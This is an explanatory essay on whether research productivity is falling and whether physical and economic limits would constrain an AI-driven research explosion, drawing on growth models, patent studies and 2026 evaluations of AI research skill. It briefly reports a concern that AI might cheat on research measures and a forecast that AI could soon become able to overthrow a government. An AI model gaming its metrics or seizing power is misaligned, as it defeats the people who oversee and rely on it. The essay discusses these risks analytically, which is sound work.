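Whether research productivity fell, and by how much, depends on what counts as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues showed this with the chip data in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold, because a 35 per cent increase meant over a million times as many extra transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

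Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity differently in different fields. They used percentage growth for crops, even though yields had risen roughly linearly, and years of life saved for medicine. With percentage growth, medical research productivity would still have fallen, by a factor of 1.9. It would have risen by a factor of 1.2 if each extra year of life took a fixed percentage more ideas than the year before.

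These objections damage the title's use of the word "ideas" much more than they damage the measurements. Bloom and colleagues admitted that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Percentage growth is sensible for living standards, which people usually compare in percentages, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries researchers made or how many remain.

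### The research equation

Economists often summarise these findings in one equation:

g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly percentage growth, S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures how strongly growth responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. At 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41 per cent.

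β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same growth. If β is 1, the growth from a given effort halves each time technology doubles.

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips (S) rose 18-fold and the number of transistors on a chip (A) rose about 1.2-million-fold, while the growth rate (g) hardly changed. The extra effort must therefore have offset the extra difficulty, so 18^λ = 1,200,000^β. If λ is 1, then β = ln 18 / ln 1,200,000, or about 0.2, which means that each doubling of the number of transistors raised the research needed for the next doubling by about 15 per cent.

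Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3.1 for the whole economy, so each time technology doubles, the same percentage growth takes nearly nine times as much research. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year in chips, compared with 5 per cent in the whole economy, but only because chip technology doubled so often.

The chip data give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, β would be 0.1 and the equation would fit equally well. A large fall in output per researcher may therefore come partly from harder problems and partly from crowding, with more people pursuing the same ideas at once.

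### Falling productivity without a finite stock

The equation contains no maximum value of A. If research effort stayed constant, technology would keep improving for ever, though more and more slowly. Starting from a level A₀ and a growth rate g₀, it would reach this level after t years:

A = A₀ × (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

If β is 3.1 and growth starts at 1.5 per cent a year, technology would reach 1.75 times its present level after a century, 3.5 times after a thousand years and about 7 times after ten thousand. Discovery would never end, but it would slow so much that people might think it had. Records also become rarer in Jones's model of recipes, however many untested recipes remain.

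The stock of discoveries can also be finite without research productivity falling noticeably. Suppose growth per researcher is proportional to 1 − A/M, where A is the level of technology and M is its ceiling. When technology has reached 10 per cent of the ceiling, research productivity is still 90 per cent of its original level. An 18-fold fall would mean that technology had reached about 94 per cent of the ceiling.

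This simple version of depletion fails for chips. It implies that the number of transistors on a chip could rise by only another 6 per cent from its 2014 level. But in 2023, Apple's M3 Max had about 16 times as many as Intel's largest processor of 2014. Some other kind of depletion may still be occurring, but the fall in research productivity does not show how much more improvement is possible.

### Rival explanations

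One explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. According to the blog Nintil, this fits the evidence in physics, and it resembles Rescher's argument about the rising cost of instruments. If this explanation is right, research productivity should start high in a new field and fall as the field matures, even if the researchers, funding and tools are as good as before.

Another possible cause is that each researcher has more to learn before contributing anything. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, contrasts the stirrup, whose inventor needed to know about horses, leather and ironwork, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors' age at first invention and team size both rise as knowledge accumulates. If this is the main cause, better training or tools that reduce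 the need for training should restore productivity in old fields. Undiscovered ideas could be as numerous and valuable as ever but take longer to reach.

Institutions may also have got worse. Kenny suggests that researchers are older and societies less willing to take risks. Nintil found that the estimate for chips falls much more sharply when Intel is given more weight, and wondered whether some companies had become worse at research. If institutions are the cause, productivity should vary between countries and companies that work on the same problems under different rules, and it should change when the rules change.

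Research may also have expanded faster than the supply of people who are good at it. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that researchers' average productivity falls as more workers choose research over production, because the newcomers are less good at research on average. They expect this decline to end once the share of workers in research stops growing, whereas a decline caused by harder problems would continue.

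Finally, the measures may be too narrow. If progress has moved to products and fields they don't cover, broader measures should show a smaller fall or none.

### Nielsen's two objections

Nielsen made this last argument when Patel asked him about the findings. He first objected that such studies follow one number in one field. Transistor counts, for instance, don't capture the invention of graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. GPUs opened up uses, including modern AI, that nobody could have inferred from the number of transistors on a chip.

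His second objection was that new fields keep providing new discoveries to make, which he compared to restocking a dessert buffet. When a field such as computer science opens up, 21-year-olds can make major discoveries without first spending decades mastering earlier work.

The two objections are linked, because a study that follows one number is likely to miss a new field. Suppose a field's research productivity halves every ten years, but a new field opens every ten years and all researchers move to it. A study of any single field would show a steep decline, even though researchers were, on average, as productive as ever.

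Patel replied that new fields soon become expensive too. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, took off only about 15 years ago, but advancing it now costs billions of dollars. He also found it hard to think of other recent fields like it. Nielsen attributed this partly to fashion. He said one field is always the most successful, and without deep learning people might be talking about the gene-editing tool CRISPR instead.

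Bloom and colleagues anticipated the point about new fields and tested it with figures for the whole economy. GPUs and biotechnology contribute to national output even if studies of crops or transistors leave them out. If new fields had fully replaced the discoveries that had been used up, research productivity for the whole economy would have stayed level, but it fell 41-fold.

Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. It covers all the output that labour and capital leave unexplained, so it also reflects recessions and regulation. It fell in the United States during the 2008 recession, although no technical knowledge had been lost. It also largely misses the value of free products such as online maps.

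Even so, measurement errors cannot plausibly explain the whole fall in research productivity. Research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, so if technology improved by 2 per cent a year then, constant research productivity would imply growth of more than 40 per cent a year now. Doubling or tripling the official growth rate would still leave a large decline in productivity.

So new fields have not replenished the supply quickly enough to keep percentage growth per researcher constant. Nielsen accepts that there seem to be diminishing returns but doubts that they are "intrinsic", meaning built into nature. Before about 1700 progress was slow and irregular, partly for lack of good ideas and partly for lack of institutions that trained, funded and protected researchers. Once people had both, progress surged. Nielsen thinks another change in circumstances could have a similar effect,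 perhaps one that improved the minds doing the research.

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the growth rate depends on the balance between the two. Growth has accelerated over most of history, which suggests that people's improvement has usually outweighed the increasing difficulty. That is evidence against a permanent slowdown, although much of the acceleration came from more people doing research, and populations may stop growing.

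### Patents and profits

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by counting patents instead of inferring them from growth. It links patents to Census Bureau records on all American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D fell among publicly traded companies, as earlier researchers had found, but rose among all companies.

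Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from a 2025 version of the study. The average company's ratio of patents to R&D spending rose by 50 per cent after 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per R&D dollar tripled. The text of a breakthrough patent differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests other inventors built on it.

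The kinds of companies producing these breakthroughs have also changed, which supports Nielsen's objections. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, when companies in information, management and professional services produced 66 per cent. A study limited to manufacturing would have missed most of the recent breakthroughs.

Fort and colleagues then estimated how the number of patents a company gets changes with its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent increase in R&D went with about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by 2016 with about 4.8 per cent more. In the research equation, this is mainly evidence that λ has risen. To test whether discoveries had become harder to make in general, they checked whether companies were getting fewer patents after allowing for their research effort. They found a statistically significant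 long-term decline in only two of 18 versions of the test.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies may have started to patent smaller inventions and changes in the law can affect the number of patents. Fort and colleagues argue that if the quality of patented inventions had fallen, the link between patents and company growth should have weakened, but it has not. They acknowledge that the most important ideas may go unpatented, and that those ideas may have become harder to find.

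If ideas are still plentiful, something else must explain slow growth. Fort and colleagues found that growth unrelated to a company's own patents had declined. One possible reason they give is that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk attributes slow growth to markets, citing research that less productive companies have gained market share and that companies behind the leaders no longer catch up as they used to.

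According to Asterisk, share prices now rise less when a company receives a patent. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good inventions less than they once did. But share prices would also rise less if the inventions themselves had become less valuable.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled. They also argue that if research productivity within companies had fallen by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, managers would have noticed and cut spending, but spending grew.

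Their explanation is that companies make one another's inventions obsolete faster. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. Lotus replaced it as market leader in 1983. This kind of rivalry can make research very profitable without much benefit to the economy. If one company replaces a product worth $100 to each customer with one worth $102, it may win the whole market, but each customer's gain is at most $2. The doubling of returns is therefore good evidence that research is still profitable for companies, but weaker evidence that discoveries are as easy to make as before.

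### Whether science has become less disruptive

The 2023 *Nature* study that Horgan cited used an index of how far a new paper displaces the work it builds on. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated it from later citations:

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, the index is 0.1. Scores near 1 mean that later researchers stopped citing the older work. The average score fell by more than 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

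The Belgian critique concerned papers whose references are missing from the database. With no references on record, B and R are both zero, so the paper in the example would score the maximum of 1 instead of 0.1. If the gaps are more common among older papers, those papers will look more disruptive than they were. Other critics have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. This makes later papers more likely to cite at least one of the same sources as the paper being scored, which lowers the index without any change in the science.

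Park, Leahey and Funk maintain that the decline is real. If so, it resembles the pattern in chips, because they found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. But the disruptiveness of patents fell steeply over much of the period in which Fort and colleagues found more breakthroughs per dollar. The first measure uses citations and the second uses text, and they cannot both reliably indicate an invention's importance.

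### How to isolate depletion

If discoveries are getting harder mainly because little improvement remains, research productivity should have fallen most in technologies close to their physical limits, such as wind turbines, which have only about a fifth left to gain in efficiency. Chips are evidence against this explanation, but nobody has compared enough technologies to establish a pattern.

To test whether institutions contribute to the decline, a funding agency could randomly assign applicants to ordinary grants or to longer ones with fewer conditions, then have judges rate the results without knowing which kind of grant paid for them. If the second group did much better on the same kinds of problems, at least part of the decline would be reversible. A similar experiment could give some new researchers a faster way to learn what is already known in a mature field. If they soon matched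 the output of earlier generations, the burden of learning would be a better explanation than a shortage of ideas.

The hardest part is comparing discoveries from different periods while keeping the researcher the same. AI might make this possible. Researchers could train several versions of one system, each only on documents written before a different cutoff date, such as 1900, 1930 or 1960. They could then measure how much computation each version needed to make discoveries that people made in the decade after its cutoff.

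If an AI model needed much more computation to make later discoveries than earlier ones, that would be strong evidence that the problems themselves had become harder. If the amount of computation stayed level, any slowdown in discovery would more likely be due to researchers' training, institutions or the supply of talent. The test would work only if the model's training documents contained no hints from later years, and if the chosen discoveries were equally important and easy to check. It would also cover only discoveries that people eventually made.

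## How far would these limits hold back an AI-driven research explosion?

The limits on AI are probably too distant to prevent a research explosion, though they would eventually stop one. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much progress extra research brings and how much of that research has to wait for experiments.

### The research equation with AI researchers

In the equation g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β), research effort (S) has so far come from people, whose numbers depend only loosely on the level of technology (A). If AI systems do the research, better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose an improvement in software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs. The same chips can then run twice as many of them. If S rises in proportion to A, and c is a constant, the equation becomes:

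g = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If they are equal, technology grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Each doubling of technology takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

A ceiling, M, adds one more factor:

g = c × A^(λ − β) × (1 − A/M)

This is the same factor as in the earlier model of a finite stock of discoveries, and it makes little difference until only about three doublings remain.

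Forethought's rough estimate was that AI software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and progress then continues unhindered until it stops at the ceiling. The table compares that ceiling with one only 10 doublings away, which would allow roughly a thousandfold improvement:

| Each doubling takes | λ − β | Time to a ceiling 10 doublings away | Time to a ceiling 43 doublings away |
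|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent less time than the last | 0.32 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| The same time as the last | 0 | 10 years | 43 years |
| 20 per cent more time than the last | −0.26 | 26 years | 12,700 years |

The returns to research determine whether an explosion happens, while the ceiling determines where it stops. When progress accelerates, the lower ceiling ends it only about six months sooner, although the final technology is more than eight billion times less capable. When progress slows, the higher ceiling hardly matters to anyone alive today, because the second ten doublings alone take about 160 years.

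A nearby ceiling could matter more if it slowed progress long before technology reached it. Suppose the growth rate falls in proportion to the number of doublings left, so that it has halved by the midpoint. With 43 doublings available, the accelerating case still takes less than six years. With 10, it takes about eight years instead of 4.5, and no doubling takes less than about eight months, which would be fast progress but hardly an explosion.

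Delays in the research itself could matter more than the ceiling. In the accelerating case, the 43rd doubling would take 45 minutes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that developers need about three months to train a leading model, although they can test some improvements to a finished model within a day. If every doubling took at least three months, reaching the distant ceiling would take 13 years instead of five.

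### Are the returns high enough?

The ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. For chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues give a ratio of about 4.8, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. An explosion could therefore still happen while research productivity falls, if effort grows fast enough to outweigh the decline.

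For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for this ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, technology would reach the distant ceiling in about nine years with a ratio of 1.2 and in about two and a half years with a ratio of 3.6. With a ratio of 0.4, it would double only four times in the first 34 years.

Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress. They raise the odds to 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if robots also build the chip factories. These figures exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The more likely forms of explosion would take longer to start, because chipmakers need many months to adopt new technology and produce a large stock of new chips, and new factories take years to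 build.

The position of the ceiling is even less certain. The paper's summary allows 13 orders of magnitude for software, but its main text allows 12. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the people who built that model called its estimates of the limits "especially speculative", because they came largely from asking various people to guess. In the accelerating example, however, lowering the ceiling from 13 orders of magnitude to 12 would change the arrival date by less than a day.

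The ratio for the whole economy is only about 0.3, using Bloom and colleagues' value for β. At that ratio, progress would slow sharply if research effort rose only in proportion to technology. An explosion across the whole economy would need research effort to grow much faster than technology, for instance because companies kept adding computers.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that effort will probably grow that fast. They ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. People would land on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

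They estimate that human research effort rises by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends multiply the possible number of AI researchers by 25 each year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow hundreds of times faster than before.

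MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The research equation gives a similar requirement. If λ is 1, effort would have to rise about 850-fold to do in ten years what human researchers would do in a hundred. The value of β makes no difference, because the problems to be solved are the same in both cases. If crowding lowers λ to 0.5, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold. That is more than the 10,000-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow after accounting for experimental delays, but far below ten million.

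The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that thinking can replace the other things research needs, such as experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem but reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that robots could eventually run many more experiments at once, and that because overall progress is an average, rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine.

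The last reply depends on what people want from progress. A century's worth of theorems would not help a patient waiting for a drug. The reply also fails wherever a technology needs advances in several fields, because the slowest field then limits how fast the technology can develop.

### Thorstad's doubts and Shulman's reply

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts bottlenecks among five reasons for doubting that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In general, if a fraction f of the work cannot speed up and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall gain is:

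1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speedup, which would be impossible if more than a tenth of the work had to continue at its old speed. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including seven years of trials in people. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only 1.7 times faster. But AI could run trials of more drugs at once, or pick ones less likely to fail, so the number of new drugs could rise faster than the speed of developing each one.

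Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He says AI cannot escape this because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. That is a good reason to expect β to be above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ.

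He argues from physical limits that growth must stop somewhere. He points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chip factories now cost billions of dollars. These facts show that one route to better computing is getting harder, but not that AI will reach a limit before it becomes much more capable than people.

He also doubts whether intelligence keeps up with computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds.

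Thorstad's remaining point is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He means forecasts like a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, each later doubling takes about 42 per cent less time than the last, and intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires much less, since in their conservative case AI does not speed up its own progress at all. So Thorstad's arguments are strongest against an explosion lasting months and weaker against a decade of very fast progress.

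In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives a different answer to the worry about declining returns. He accepts that extra intelligence sometimes achieves little. Weather is chaotic, so even with an economy a trillion times larger, we might forecast local storms only about a week further ahead. But his case for explosive growth mainly requires AI to match the best human workers and then make copies of itself. Similarly, Japan's workers don't need to be cleverer than Singapore's to produce more in total, because there are many more of them doing similar work.

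Copying helps production more than discovery, because a second car factory can make as many cars as the first, while a second team that makes the same discovery adds nothing. In one scenario from the programme's introduction, the supply of outstanding AI researchers rises from 10,000 to 10 million. That would make progress 1,000 times faster if λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, were 1, but only about 32 times faster if it were 0.5. Shulman expects the machine economy on Earth to be limited eventually by how much waste heat the planet can radiate into space.

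### Amodei's limiting factors

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their experiments can test.
- **Inherent complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
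- **Constraints from people.** Laws, ethics and habits slow down clinical trials and new infrastructure.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the last item resembles the argument from a finite nature, and it depends on what the laws forbid, not on how many there are. Amodei does not mention a shortage of elements or of useful inventions. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because intelligence can gradually find ways around the other obstacles, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer animals. The first four factors vary enormously between fields, so comparing fields provides the best evidence.

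### Research that needs only computation

Mathematics avoids most of Amodei's obstacles, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for a physical experiment. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel also credits AI with hundreds of other important results.

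These results complicate Thorstad's fishing analogy. Leading mathematicians had failed for decades to solve some of the problems, so these were not the easy fish. AI found many of the solutions by persistently combining ideas from different areas, which suggests that the ideas were available but nobody had put them together. In the research equation, that is an increase in θ or S. The results do not show that β is zero, since the next problems could be harder for AI too.

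AI may be worse at asking good questions than at answering them. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. If that continues, AI could answer people's questions faster than anyone poses new ones. Mathematics would then appear to be running out of discoveries because too few new questions were being asked.

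### Research that needs experiments on computers

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science, since it requires experiments but they run on chips. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because developers care mainly about whether a method works and much less about theory. Cindy Wu objected that much of the work is choosing measures that the AI can't cheat on. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have measures that are hard to cheat on, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

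*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting the best training data for a small language model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the AI was compared with the best human attempt.

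The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much chip time as the experts to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

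The quality of the final results improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period when measured against the experts' scores. AI was therefore reaching expert-level results sooner, but improvement in the best results showed no sign of accelerating. The trend in final quality may matter more for a research explosion.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' work for new ideas. They classified 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new ideas was not peculiar to AI. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a fundamental invention.

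The tasks were easier than real research in other ways. They came with a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of them, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. That comparison is uncertain, and the experts were not tested without the score. The models also did not have to choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

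Choosing better experiments could still make progress self-sustaining. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. In that model, software progress sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 17 per cent. The original estimate was only 9 per cent, but better experiments could add up to about 16 per cent more. Progress would then sustain itself under most of the model's assumptions, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, it would do so under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none if experiments also take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

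METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

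METR found no bottleneck or steep decline in returns yet, a finding Mowshowitz highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This is evidence against AI software reaching a ceiling in the next year or so, but not later. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A single doubling of speed also cannot show whether the next doubling will come sooner.

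### Research that needs physical experiments

Automated laboratories have sped up some physical research, but mainly where experiments are quick and easy to repeat. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, the system cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method.

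A laboratory with ten times as many robots could test ten times as many mixtures in each round, but six rounds would take just as long because the model could not learn from a round until its reactions had finished. TasteVal is also sequential, allowing only one experiment at a time. In both cases, choosing better experiments helps by reducing the number of rounds.

In materials research, predictions can also far outnumber experimental results. One AI system predicted 68,000 superconductors but led to only four in the laboratory.

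AI would least speed up experiments with long built-in delays. A doctor who wants to know whether a cancer treatment keeps patients alive for five years has to wait five years, unless AI finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Physicists looking for element 120 may need months of beam time for each atom. AI could suggest a better reaction, but they would still need beam time to produce the atoms. More accelerators would help, but they take years to build.

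An explosion would therefore probably be uneven. Mathematics and software could change within months, while particle physics and medicine sped up much less. The difference would come from the time and equipment that experiments require, so it would not be evidence of how many discoveries each field has left.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Patel used to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to take at least most of a decade. On 13 November he wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects it to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include rapid progress in mathematics, METR's findings, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. He thinks automated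 research could achieve in one year as much progress as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He means that AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

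Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also forecast a short timeline that month. He sees a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows its development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Patel relies on recent acceleration and on the ease of checking results in AI research. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that software improvements would keep leading to further improvements without more chips and data. In the research equation, they disagree about whether λ exceeds β when other resources stay fixed. Neither argument depends on a finite stock of discoveries. Erdil expects the process to die out at some point, as does anyone who accepts that there is a ceiling, but that is compatible with either forecast.

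A change in estimated returns can shift such forecasts by years. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, without any change in the physical limits. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that AI improves at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

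### How to recognise a binding limit

If AI progress slowed in 2028, researchers would have to identify the cause by testing which extra resource sped it up again. If more chips restored progress, the constraint was computing power, and if a new robotic laboratory did, it was experiments. If ten times as many AI researchers produced only a little more progress, the returns from adding researchers were low, but the limit was still some way off.

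At a true ceiling, by contrast, teams using unrelated methods would get stuck at nearly the same performance, extra resources would achieve almost nothing, and their results would be close to a limit calculated from physics or mathematics. Solar cells with a single band gap come close to this pattern, and manufacturers have responded by changing the design. AI software has no such calculated limit, so a plateau there would be harder to interpret.

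One part of TasteVal shows what such a test could look like for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Scores vary slightly when an experiment is repeated, so even a perfect forecaster would have some minimum error. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a crude guess and this minimum. On the present trend, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030. If several companies' models then stopped improving just above the minimum, it would clearly be limiting them, though only on this task.

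Another test could detect a shrinking stock of discoveries. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers could do something similar by running two AI systems separately on the same field. If the first makes n₁ discoveries, the second makes n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

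n₁ × n₂ / m

If one system makes 200 discoveries and the other makes 300, the estimated total is 1,000 if they share 60 and 12,000 if they share only five. A rising overlap over several years would suggest that the field was running out of discoveries, at least of the sort those systems can make. The systems would have to be substantially different, because two models trained on the same documents might make the same discoveries as a result of that shared training, and the estimate would then be too low.
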